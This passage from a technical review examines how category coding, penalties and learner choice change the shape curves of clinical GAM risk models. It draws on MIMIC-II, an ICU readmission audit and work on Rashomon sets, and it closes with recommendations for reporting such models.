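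| Admission type | Share of patients | Effect against planned | Centred effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 50% | 0 | −0.315 |
| Urgent | 30% | 0.4 | +0.085 |
| Emergency | 15% | 0.9 | +0.585 |
| Transfer from another hospital | 5% | 1.2 | +0.885 |

The last two columns describe the same model, but urgent patients seem to have a clearly raised risk in the first of these and are close to average in the second.

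One-hot coding gives a third set of values. If planned admissions are the reference, the column for transfers has heights of 0 for "no" and 1.2 for "yes". Centring that column alone gives −0.06 and +1.14. Comparing +1.14 with the +0.885 in the table would show a difference of 0.255 log-odds that comes only from the coding. A transfer patient also gets −0.12 from the urgent column and −0.135 from the emergency column, which brings the total to +0.885. Before comparing models, an analyst should therefore add up the contributions of all the columns for each level and centre the result. NodeGAM has a function that converts one-hot curves back to a single variable.

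If all four levels have a column, the columns' effects are not unique even after centring. Every patient has a "yes" in exactly one column, so a model can add 0.2 to all four "yes" effects and subtract 0.2 from the intercept without changing any prediction. The planned column would then show a harmful effect of 0.2 instead of none.

This problem affects Mueller and colleagues' comparison on MIMIC-III, which plots separate columns for elective, emergency and urgent admissions. The axis labels for emergency admissions run from −0.05 to 0.05 for GAMformer and from −0.2 to 0.2 for the EBM, while the labels for the other two types are the same for both models. If the three columns cover every patient, the emergency plots alone can't show how much the models disagree, because the columns' effects may be shifted by a different constant in each model. The five ethnicity columns have the same problem.

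### Penalties make the reference level matter

When a model penalizes the size of the effects, the choice of reference category changes its predictions, because the penalty pulls the other categories towards the reference. Without a penalty, the choice changes only which category the effects are measured against.

To see how much, take 1,000 patients with the admission types above and an average risk of about 12%. Each patient then contributes about 0.1 units of information on the log-odds scale. Suppose the model adds a penalty of ½ × 5 × (sum of the squared column effects). A level with n patients and its own column keeps a fraction

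0.1n / (0.1n + 5)

of its distance from the intercept. That is 91% for planned admissions, 86% for urgent ones, 75% for emergencies and 50% for transfers. The intercept, which is also the height of the reference, adjusts to give the best overall fit. The table shows the approximate centred effects.

| Admission type | No penalty | Planned as reference | Transfer as reference | All four columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
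| Planned | −0.315 | −0.181 | −0.258 | −0.266 |
| Urgent | +0.085 | +0.047 | +0.118 | +0.104 |
| Emergency | +0.585 | +0.393 | +0.518 | +0.494 |
| Transfer | +0.885 | +0.352 | +0.316 | +0.553 |

With planned admissions as the reference, the penalty shrinks the effect of transfers so much that they appear less risky than emergencies. The effect also shrinks when transfers are the reference, because the penalty is smaller when the reference is closer to the other three levels, and misplacing 50 patients barely worsens the fit. With a column for each of the four levels, the levels shrink towards a middle value, which approaches the patient average as the penalty grows. The data and the penalty are the same in all three cases, yet the odds of death for transfers are 1.7, 1.8 or 2.3 times those for planned admissions, depending on the coding, compared with 3.3 times without a penalty.

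Learners penalise categories differently. Chang and colleagues used a squared penalty for logistic regression. A spline's bending penalty has no effect on a yes/no column, since a line through two points doesn't bend. FLAM penalises every step, so how often it penalises an unusual level depends on the coding. In the earlier example, the group of 20 patients had a dip of 0.5 that disappeared when the group was placed between its neighbours. In its own column, the group needs only one step and keeps about half of its effect.

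### Arbitrary numbers create false neighbours

Number codes often follow alphabetical order, so here emergency is 0, planned is 1, transfer is 2 and urgent is 3. This puts transfers, the most dangerous type, between the two safest, planned and urgent.

Coding the categories alphabetically can completely hide their effect when a smoother is fitted. With these codes, the best straight line through the four effects has a slope of 0.007 and explains less than 0.1% of their variation across patients. If the codes run from the lowest risk to the highest, a straight line explains 99%. A flexible spline can bend to follow the alphabetical codes, but its penalty discourages this, so it tends to average the effect of transfers with those of the categories with adjacent codes.

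Tree learners do not have to draw a line, but a single split can only separate low codes from high ones. A tree that treats the levels as unordered has more choice. Four levels can form two groups in seven ways, and ten levels in 511. *Histograms and Binning*, part of the documentation of the H2O machine-learning package, describes a shortcut: sort the levels by their average outcome, find the best split in that order, and then restore the original order. The first split in the example shows the difference:

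| Coding | Best first split | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered levels | Planned and urgent against emergency and transfer | 77% |
| One column for each of the four levels | Planned against the rest | 70% |
| Numbers in alphabetical order | Emergency against the rest | 42% |

Later trees can correct a poor first split, so with enough boosting rounds all three codings give the same four heights. The differences matter most when training stops early or when a level has few patients. Isolating transfers in the alphabetical code takes two cuts, but the default EBM tree makes only one. According to InterpretML, datasets with categories often benefit from trees with three groups, which can isolate a middle code in one step.

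Sorting by outcome also has a drawback, because if two levels have the same true risk, chance decides which ranks higher, and a split between them then fits the chance difference as if it were real. InterpretML has a smoothing setting for categories, meant to reduce this noise for levels with little data.

Declaring a variable nominal can also change the curves of other variables. By default, InterpretML applies a scale factor of 5 to nominal variables, which makes the algorithm focus more on them. If admission type and a laboratory value share an effect, the model may therefore attribute more of it to admission type and less to the laboratory value. The scale factor would not apply if admission type were entered as numbers.

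### Rare levels

With separate columns, greedy boosting selects each level based only on the error its own column removes, which puts rare levels at a disadvantage. In the example, the best split of the unordered variable removes 2.6 times as much squared error as the transfer column can. If transfers made up 0.5% of the patients instead of 5%, their column would remove roughly a tenth as much error, and boosting could choose many other variables first. Training may then stop before the learner has fitted transfers at all, which leaves them at the same height as the reference level.

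In an unordered variable, a rare level shares the height of one of the groups the tree forms when it splits the common levels. InterpretML also combines levels that have fewer than ten patients. This avoids extreme estimates, but it may assign the same effect to rare diagnoses that are medically unrelated.

Some models leave out rare levels by design. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) presents an additive model built from readable rules. For a yes-or-no outcome, a level gets its own term only if it has enough patients and a statistical test suggests that its outcome rate is unusual. A missing term can therefore mean the level has an ordinary outcome rate or too few patients had it. On a heart disease dataset, FlagGAM's AUC was 0.880, against 0.895 for an EBM without interactions. The two models differ in many other ways, so this gap does not measure the effect of dropping levels.

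The coding also determines how a model scores a level that did not occur in training. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* shows that a fitted EBM stores a nominal variable as a lookup table and gives unknown levels a score of zero, which is the patient average on a centred curve. In a one-hot model that leaves out planned admissions, an unknown type has "no" in every column, so the patient gets the score for a planned admission, −0.315. The EBM would give the same patient odds of death 1.37 times as high. If the analyst uses number codes and assigns 4 to the new type, a tree learner gives it the same score as code 3, while a spline continues along its slope.

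### Three categories in MIMIC-II

The Glasgow Coma Scale is the easiest clinical variable to code. The original score runs from 3 to 15, but the MIMIC-II plot in the *Supplementary Material for Neural Additive Models* has codes from 1 to 5. Higher codes still mean a less severe coma, so pooling neighbouring levels makes sense, and one-hot coding would discard the order of the levels. However, the recoding hides any change in risk within a level. It also makes all steps equally wide, which affects splines and neural networks but not trees, which use only the order.

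Mueller and colleagues take the similar coma curves of GAMformer and the EBM as evidence that GAMformer handles categorical data well. But the coma score is ordered and its trend is steady, so it is a weak test of this. The labels on the two coma axes span similar ranges, 0.6 and 0.75 log-odds, but at different heights, so part of the visible difference may disappear if both curves are centred on the same patients.

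The AIDS variable has only two levels, so coding it as numbers, as an unordered variable or as a single column describes the same two groups. A false order therefore can't explain why GAMformer's effect appears to be about a tenth of the EBM's. Sampling noise is also unlikely to explain the whole gap. If 1% of the 24,508 patients had AIDS, the standard error of the effect would be about 0.2, while the gap appears to be about 0.9 from the axis labels.

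GAMformer's bins remain a possible cause. Each bin represents 1/64 of the patients, or 1.6%, so a condition that affects 1% does not fill a bin. Mueller and colleagues do not say how their rule for categories rounds such small shares. They could test this explanation by adding an artificial yes/no variable with a known effect and varying the share of patients coded yes. If the fitted effect changed abruptly near multiples of 1.6%, the bins would be responsible.

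The flat curve for admission type in the published NAM has several possible causes. One is the output penalty, which was stronger for MIMIC-II, at 0.3, than for any other dataset in the supplement. Its influence on a single variable can be estimated. The penalty is divided among 17 variables, which gives 0.3/17 = 0.018 per squared log-odds. At the average risk of 12.25%, the prediction error rises by about ½ × 0.1225 × 0.8775 = 0.054 per squared log-odds. An effect unrelated to the other variables should therefore keep about

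0.054 / (0.054 + 0.018) = 75%

of its size. This penalty counts each patient equally, so it shrinks rare and common levels by the same proportion, towards the patient average. It would weaken a real effect but not flatten it.

Numbering the categories in a poor order could flatten a smooth curve, but this NAM's ExU units can fit jumps. The EBM's effect for admission type was also small, even though trees can easily separate a few codes. Admission type most likely adds little once the model includes the other 16 variables. Death rates may still differ across admission types, but age, coma score and laboratory values may already account for those differences.

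### When the data determine the effects of categories

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, give an exact way to split a model's predictions into effects of single variables and interactions when all variables are categorical. They build each effect from simple functions that already average zero over the patients. For admission type, with transfer as the last level, the function for urgent admissions is

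- 1/0.30 = 3.33 for urgent patients
- −1/0.05 = −20 for transfers
- 0 for everyone else

Its average is 0.30 × 3.33 − 0.05 × 20 = 0. Weighted sums of three such functions can produce any centred set of four heights, so the result for this variable does not depend on which level comes last.

The full decomposition is unique if every possible combination of levels occurs. Ferrere and colleagues use two yes/no variables to show what can go wrong when combinations are missing. If the two variables are always equal, a model can assign the whole effect to either one. If the only missing combination is "yes" on both, the single-variable effects are still unique in a model without an interaction term, but the data can't separate an interaction from them.

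One-hot coding splits admission type into separate columns, such as urgent and transfer. No patient is both an urgent admission and a transfer, so any interaction between those two columns is fictitious, but a method that treats them as separate variables may still report one. Keeping admission type as a single variable avoids this.

Combinations that could occur are often missing from the data as well. In MIMIC-II, coma score (five levels), kidney function (five), temperature (seven) and yes/no indicators for AIDS, lymphoma and metastatic cancer already give 1,400 combinations. In 175 of these the patient has all three diseases, and most of those 175 are probably empty. An additive model doesn't need every combination, but it needs enough overlap. If one unit of the hospital received all the transfers and nobody else, no learner could separate the effect of being a transfer from the effect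 of being in that unit.

When combinations are missing, the method of Ferrere and colleagues goes through the candidate functions in a fixed order and keeps only those that add something new. In one test, the outcome depended on X₁, X₂ and X₃, but X₃ was an exact copy of X₂. The method left out X₃ because X₂ came first. The decomposition reproduced the model correctly, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the model's formula did not use X₃. Ferrere and colleagues note that any GAM-like decomposition of sparse categorical data has the same problem.

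### How to test whether the coding matters

There is very little direct evidence on how much coding changes the curves. Chang and colleagues compared number codes with one-hot coding on six datasets with categorical variables. The EBM was more accurate with number codes, and XGBoost was slightly more accurate on average with one-hot coding, so they used the better coding for each. They do not report the accuracies. They say that coding can also affect the shape plots, but they do not say by how much. No published study appears to have varied the coding on clinical data and measured the change in the curves in log-odds.

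This coding choice was fair for comparing accuracy, but it complicates the comparison of curves. If the EBM and XGBoost produce different curves for a categorical variable, the cause could be either the algorithm or the coding.

An analyst can separate the two with a recoding test:

1. Choose one learner and fit it with several codings: as an unordered variable, with the number codes in different orders, and with one column per level and at least two different references. Four levels have 24 possible orders, or 12 if reversed orders count as the same, so it is feasible to try them all.
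2. Repeat the tuning for each coding, but keep the patients, the splits and the random seeds the same.
3. Add up the columns so that each level has one height, and centre the heights over the same patients.
4. Calculate the mean absolute difference between codings and compare it with the refit noise of each coding.
5. List the difference for each level, along with its numbers of patients and deaths.

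The last step makes differences in rare levels easier to see. In the penalty example, the mean absolute difference between using planned admissions as the reference and using all four columns is 0.085, but it is 0.20 for transfers alone.

Renaming or reordering the levels of a nominal variable should hardly change its curve. If the curve changes by more than the refit noise, the software is probably treating the codes as numbers. Shuffling the levels of an ordered variable, such as the coma score, would destroy real information. It is better to compare fits that treat the variable as numeric and as unordered, or to change the spacing of the codes from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 2, 3, 4, 8. The new spacing should barely affect a tree learner, but it may change a spline.

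If two codings give clearly different heights, the next check is to compare observed and predicted deaths within each level, using patients held out from fitting. Suppose planned admissions have a risk of 8.3%, so that the true risk for transfers is 23%. The penalised model with planned admissions as the reference predicts about 15% for transfers. Among 50 new transfer patients, that prediction implies about 7.5 deaths, while the true risk implies about 11.5. The standard deviation of the number of deaths under the model is 2.5, so a gap of four deaths could still be chance. With 200 transfer patients, the gap would be more than three standard deviations, enough to reject the model's estimate for that level.

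## Deciding what a curve in a clinical risk model can be trusted for

A GAM's curves show exactly how that model calculates a patient's risk, even if another learner fits different curves to the same patients. Disagreement between learners becomes a problem when a reader uses the curves to draw conclusions about the patients themselves, for example that urea matters more than creatinine or that risk falls at a certain blood pressure.

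A hospital might use a model to calculate risks, to explain one patient's score, to find and remove faults in the model, or to learn about a disease or treatment. Each use requires a different kind of agreement between learners.

### Calculating a risk

A patient's predicted risk depends only on the sum of the curves, so learners don't have to agree on any single curve. The predictions have to be accurate and well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients with a predicted 20% risk of death die.

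Two models with the same overall accuracy can predict different risks for the same patient. In the example of the two kidney tests with a correlation of 0.95, model A had slopes of 0.6 and 0, and model B had slopes of 0.3 and 0.3. If a patient's results are 2 and 1 standard deviations above average, model A adds 1.2 to the log-odds and model B adds 0.9. With an intercept of −2.10, the predicted risks are 29% and 23%. Only about one patient in 600 has results that far apart, so the difference hardly affects average accuracy, but it could affect that patient's care.

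Some newer tools measure this spread for each patient. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) builds on Rashomon capacity, a measure of how far the predictions of nearly optimal models can spread for a single case. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) presents a dashboard that plots the range of predictions for each case. A hospital could use this range to identify patients whose score depends heavily on the choice of model.

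### Explaining one patient's score

If both kidney tests are 2 standard deviations above average, together they add 1.2 to the score in either model. In model A all of it comes from the first test, while in model B each test contributes 0.6. Each explanation correctly describes how its model computed the score, which is enough for a doctor who wants to know why the software flagged this patient.

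The doctor can't learn from either explanation which test reflects the patient's actual problem. That would require different learners to give each test a similar contribution, and here only the sums match. Saying that kidney function adds 1.2 is safer than naming one of the tests.

### Finding and removing faults

An auditor needs the curves of the exact model the hospital will use. Other learners are still useful, because a fault that is hard to see in one model may be obvious in another. A model with no suspicious curves may still be unsafe. Chang and colleagues warn that a sparse model can appear free of racial bias because the bias has moved into a correlated variable such as postcode.

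Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, tested this kind of audit on a real model. They trained an EBM on 15,589 intensive-care stays at a hospital in Münster, Germany. The outcome was death or a return to intensive or intermediate care within three days of discharge to a normal ward, and it occurred after 5.7% of stays. They selected 80 single-variable curves from 1,423 candidate features, such as the median or trend of a laboratory value over a period, and added five pairwise terms.

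Two senior physicians and the model's developer then inspected all 85 functions in four hours, about three minutes each. They had agreed beforehand on four kinds of problem, and a function could have more than one.

| Problem | Functions affected | Of these, removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces a health care disparity | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects an artefact of data collection | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
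| Has no clear interpretation | 17 | 10 |

The team found problems in 33 functions and removed 18 of them, including all five pairwise terms. It kept the other 15 because the problem was not clear enough or affected too few patients. One of the removed curves was based on partial thromboplastin time, a blood-clotting test. It gave patients a lower risk if their longest clotting time was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. This came from a measurement procedure for heart surgery patients that the hospital had changed in 2019. The team removed all five curves based on this test.

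Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that the inspection improved performance, but that conclusion depends on the comparison. The table gives the ROC-AUC, which is the AUC used so far, and the PR-AUC, which puts more weight on how many of the flagged patients have the outcome.

| Model | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 curves and 5 pairwise terms | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| 80 curves | 0.681 | 0.130 |
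| 67 curves left after inspection | 0.680 | 0.119 |

The gain in ROC-AUC came from dropping the pairwise terms. Removing the 13 single-variable curves barely changed the ROC-AUC and may have slightly lowered the PR-AUC, although that change is smaller than the variation between training periods (standard deviation about 0.02).

### What removing a curve achieves

Losing 13 curves may have hurt the model so little because they contained nothing useful, or because the remaining curves carry much of the same information. *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics*, a cancer research review, notes that the variables left after selection implicitly carry the effects of those removed.

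The result of removing a test depends on whether you refit the model. If you delete the first kidney test's curve from model B without refitting, the second test keeps its slope of 0.3, so half of the combined effect remains. If you refit the model without the first test, the second test's curve accounts for nearly the whole effect. Hegselmann and colleagues write that the remaining functions made the predictions, which suggests they deleted curves without refitting, but they don't say so explicitly.

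Their model has no clotting-time curves, but it retains two of the four curves for body temperature and one of the two for creatine kinase, an enzyme that indicates muscle damage. Keeping these curves matters little if the team removed the others only because nobody could interpret them. But if a curve is harmful, its effect has to be removed from the predictions as well as the plots. Heart surgery patients, for example, may still have an artificially low predicted risk if other variables identify them.

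An auditor can check this by comparing the affected patients' total log-odds before and after the removal. Accuracy on old records is a poor test of such a repair. If a model underestimates the danger of asthma because asthmatic patients received better care, correcting the error will make the model fit those records worse.

The zero in the table for health care disparities is also weak evidence. The patient's sex was a candidate feature, but the automatic selection left it out, so the team had no curve for sex to inspect. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may have removed important confounders and made them impossible to detect.

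### Learning about disease and treatment

This use has the strictest requirements for a curve. Learners with different inductive biases should produce the same pattern, apart from refit noise. The pattern should lie in a range with enough patients, and other variables should not be able to replace it. Even then, the pattern may not show what the disease or treatment does.

The invented figures below show how treatment can reverse a trend.

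| | Moderate kidney failure | Severe kidney failure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without dialysis | 25% | 40% |
| Risk of death with dialysis | 12% | 15% |
| Share of patients on dialysis | 20% | 90% |
| Risk of death in the records | 22.4% | 17.5% |

Severe kidney failure is more dangerous than milder kidney failure, with or without dialysis, but the records show a lower risk for severe cases because most of these patients receive dialysis. Any accurate learner that lacks data on who received dialysis will therefore fit a curve that falls as severity rises. If a hospital treated severe cases less because of that curve, their risk would rise back towards 40%.

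Real data contain the same kind of effect. In the pneumonia records, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* reports that the odds of death are more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. It describes these effects as insensitive to the choice of model class or algorithm. High creatinine is also associated with better survival in these records, and the paper warns that a purely data-driven system might make it a treatment goal.

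Learners can also agree because their training data reflect the same recording habit, such as filling in missing oxygen measurements with the average, or lack the same variable. *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics* describes research in which vitamin E appeared to raise or lower mortality depending on which of 13 additional variables were included. Ten learners trained on the same variables could all give an effect the wrong sign. To find out what a treatment does, researchers need data on who received it and why, or preferably a randomised trial.

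### The case for tree-based models

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs. Their best argument is that people can only fix a fault they can see. This favours trees for revealing narrow artefacts, and boosting that rotates through the features for revealing weak effects.

In their overall ranking, where lower totals are better, the EBM gets 12.5, XGBoost 13, FLAM 17, the spline 22 and logistic regression 25.5. The EBM leads only because the ranking counts using many variables as an advantage. Without that criterion, XGBoost leads with 9, followed by the EBM with 11.5 and FLAM with 12. On fidelity to the data alone, the EBM ties with the spline, behind XGBoost and FLAM.

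The ranking therefore supports using trees to find faults more strongly than it supports using EBMs to learn the true shape of a risk, because trees can add false jumps. Chang and colleagues did not study the small datasets common in research on splines, and many clinical studies are that small. They say a preference for smooth curves might make up for the lack of data in such datasets.

### The case for showing experts several models

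Zhang and colleagues want researchers to be more careful about calling additive models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use. They argue that the standard should depend on the model's purpose. A method that always returns the same curves may be enough for automating a decision, because automation mainly requires predictable behaviour. For understanding the data, they think the best current compromise is to give experts several good models.

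A clinical example supports them. Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data*, predicted six-month survival for 101 adults with a rare and often fatal inflammatory syndrome. They used random forests and boosted trees rather than GAMs. Their program starts with the most accurate model and searches for similarly accurate ones whose average prediction curves most often move in a different direction. The best model, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.81. Two boosted models with AUCs above 0.77 showed more clearly that survival falls when blood takes longer than 40 seconds to clot, which is plausible because of the risk of bleeding. A doctor who saw only the best model might have missed this.

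With 101 patients, though, both the AUC difference of 0.04 and the difference between the curves could easily be due to chance. The proposal also assumes that experts can recognise the better model. The Münster team noticed that its members tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence. They also trusted the model more when a curve was harder to interpret. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have removed different functions.

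Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, tested whether people gain better insights from a model chosen to match their preferences, though they used data on bicycle rentals instead of patients. They prepared 92 EBM configurations with similar accuracy but different variables, levels of detail and constraints. People with management experience rated some of the models, and an algorithm used the ratings to choose a model for each person in one group. Preferences differed enough that the 53 people in this group received 44 different configurations. Their conclusions from the data were no better than those of a group with randomly assigned models, scoring 1.82 out of 6 on average compared with 1.88.

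Showing experts several models is a good way to warn them that a curve is uncertain, but letting them choose a favourite doesn't resolve that uncertainty unless they have evidence from outside the data.

### Exploring all nearly optimal GAMs

Zhong and colleagues approximate the whole Rashomon set instead of using a handful of models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the many good models to noise in the world, so outcomes that are hard to predict, such as death in intensive care, should produce large Rashomon sets.

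Their GAMs are staircases. Let ω be the list of all step heights, including the intercept. The loss L(ω) is the log loss plus a penalty on large heights and a penalty on the number of steps, and the Rashomon set contains every model with L(ω) ≤ θ. In most of the experiments, θ is 1% above the lowest loss L\*. If the positions of the steps are fixed, the loss near the best model ω\* is approximately

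L(ω) ≈ L\* + ½(ω − ω\*)ᵀH(ω − ω\*)

The matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction, so the set is roughly an ellipsoid. It is longest in the directions where changing the curves raises the loss least, for example when an effect shifts between two correlated variables. The algorithm starts from this ellipsoid, then enlarges and reshapes it, with a penalty if the loss of randomly drawn models exceeds θ. This took about seven minutes for MIMIC-II. Merging two neighbouring steps means taking a slice through the ellipsoid, which takes less than a millisecond.

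An analyst can then ask questions that a single model can't answer:

- **How important must a variable be?** The program finds the lowest and highest importance the variable has in any model in the set. In MIMIC-II, the oxygen ratio, the coma score and age have relatively high minimum values, so all the good models rely on them.
- **Do the data allow an edit?** If a doctor redraws a curve, the program finds the closest model in the set. Zhong and colleagues tried two ways of removing the dip in the oxygen curve near 330. One was already in the set. The other was not, and the closest permitted curve kept a small jump.

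The best argument for this method is that refitting produces too narrow a range of models. When Zhong and colleagues trained EBMs and logistic regressions on bootstrap samples, the models were often too similar to represent the set. The models in their own set also predicted well on new patients. For MIMIC-II, the best model had a test AUC of 0.803, and 1,000 models sampled from the set averaged 0.802. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that users can find a model that fits their medical knowledge even if they could not have stated that knowledge beforehand.

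However, the size of the set depends on a tolerance that the analyst chooses. Suppose the best model with the two kidney tests is model A, and its log loss is 0.27. A tolerance of 1% is then 0.0027. Ignoring the penalties, moving an amount s of slope from the first test to the second raises the loss by

½ × 0.109 × 0.891 × 0.10 × s² ≈ 0.0049s²

This stays within the tolerance for s between about −0.75 and 0.75, so the first test's slope can be anywhere from −0.15 to 1.35. But with 9,939 patients, the slope's standard error is only 0.10, so the data rule out most of this range. A tolerance of about 0.07% would match the usual 95% interval. A wide range in a Rashomon set may therefore mean only that the analyst allowed a slightly worse fit.

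The set also contains only one kind of model, which excludes smooth splines. Its best AUC on MIMIC-II is about 0.03 below those Chang and colleagues report for several other GAMs, although the test patients differ. *CASHomon Sets* extends the idea to several model classes at once. Zhong and colleagues point out that people may struggle to make sense of so many possible sets of steps. The dashboard in *Equally Good, Yet Different* helps with a simpler version of this problem by comparing one model's three most important variables with those that most of the good models share.

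Publishing many models also creates a privacy risk. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that someone who sees more of the nearly optimal models can reconstruct more of the training data. They worked mainly with decision trees and linear models, but the concern applies to any hospital that wants to release many models trained on patient records.

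For a hospital, a tree-based GAM is good for finding faults, but a claim about the shape of a risk also needs support from a learner that isn't built from trees. The Rashomon set is most useful for checking whether an edit is compatible with the data, provided the tolerance is strict.

### A worked verdict on five curves

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A hospital has trained an EBM without interactions on 20,000 intensive-care stays, 2,400 of which ended in death. It wants to use the EBM to calculate risks, explain them to doctors and decide which patients need closer monitoring. For comparison, it has also fitted a spline GAM, FLAM and a NAM with ReLU units. All four models have similar AUCs and log losses.

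| Curve | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Rises by 1.0 to 1.1 between 50 and 85 in all four models | Trust the trend and its size for these patients |
| Urea | Rises by 0.10 to 0.80 between 20 and 60 mg/dL, depending on the learner | Interpret only together with creatinine |
| Systolic blood pressure | Dips by 0.33 at 180–184 in the EBM only | Treat the dip as unconfirmed |
| Oxygen ratio | Low risk around the average in all four models | Recode the missing values and refit before any use |
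| Chronic lung disease | −0.18 to −0.22 in all four models | Do not use to decide on monitoring |

The rise in the age curve varies by only about 0.06 between refits, and no other variable in the model predicts age well, so doctors can cite age as a reason for a high score. But the curve doesn't isolate the biology of ageing, because doctors may treat very old patients less aggressively.

The learners' curves for urea alone differ widely, but when urea and creatinine rise together, their combined contribution increases by 0.88 to 0.93 in all four models. The software should therefore show doctors a single contribution for kidney function. The urea curve is not good evidence that urea matters more or less than creatinine.

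A smooth model predicts 24 deaths among the 160 patients in the dip in the blood pressure curve, and 18 occurred. The standard deviation of the death count is about 4.5, so a shortfall of six could easily be chance. Yet the dip lowers the predicted risk for a typical patient in this range from 15% to about 11%. The hospital could smooth this part of the curve if doing so doesn't worsen the log loss on new patients in the range.

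The learners' agreement on the oxygen ratio is misleading. As in MIMIC-II, the curve shows low risk near the average because the hospital filled in missing values, 11,000 in this case, with the average. Until the hospital separates patients with a measured ratio near the average from the unmeasured ones, the curve isn't safe even for calculating the measured patients' risk.

In this model, chronic lung disease lowers the predicted odds of death by about 18%, perhaps because patients with the disease already receive closer attention. The effect is probably real, since the model has data on 2,500 of these patients, about 10% of whom died, which gives a standard error of about 0.07 in log-odds. The term is suitable for predicting how many patients will die under current care, but not for deciding who can safely be monitored less. If the hospital deletes the term, it also has to check whether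 the predicted risk for these patients rises, since another variable, such as inhaler use, may carry part of the same effect.

### What a published model should report

Hegselmann and colleagues set a good example by registering their plan in advance, publishing their code and completing TRIPOD, a standard checklist for reports on prediction models. But their paper also shows why the final list of curves needs care, because the main list includes two functions that are described as removed in a figure.

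Ordinary clinical papers can also compare explanations across models. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder*, a study of adults in Indian informal settlements, compared how its three best models ranked the variables, because their accuracy was nearly the same. GAMs allow a more detailed comparison because their curves can be compared directly.

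A paper that presents a GAM for clinical use should report:

- the learner, software version and settings, and how the analysts coded categories and missing values
- the log loss and calibration as well as the AUC
- every curve in centred log-odds, with the number of measured patients and deaths along it
- the refit noise, and the difference in log-odds from at least one learner with a different inductive bias
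- the combined contribution of strongly correlated variables
- every curve that someone removed or edited, the reason, whether they refitted the model, and how predictions changed for the affected patients
- the decisions the model is meant to support, and any treatments that could make a dangerous condition look safe
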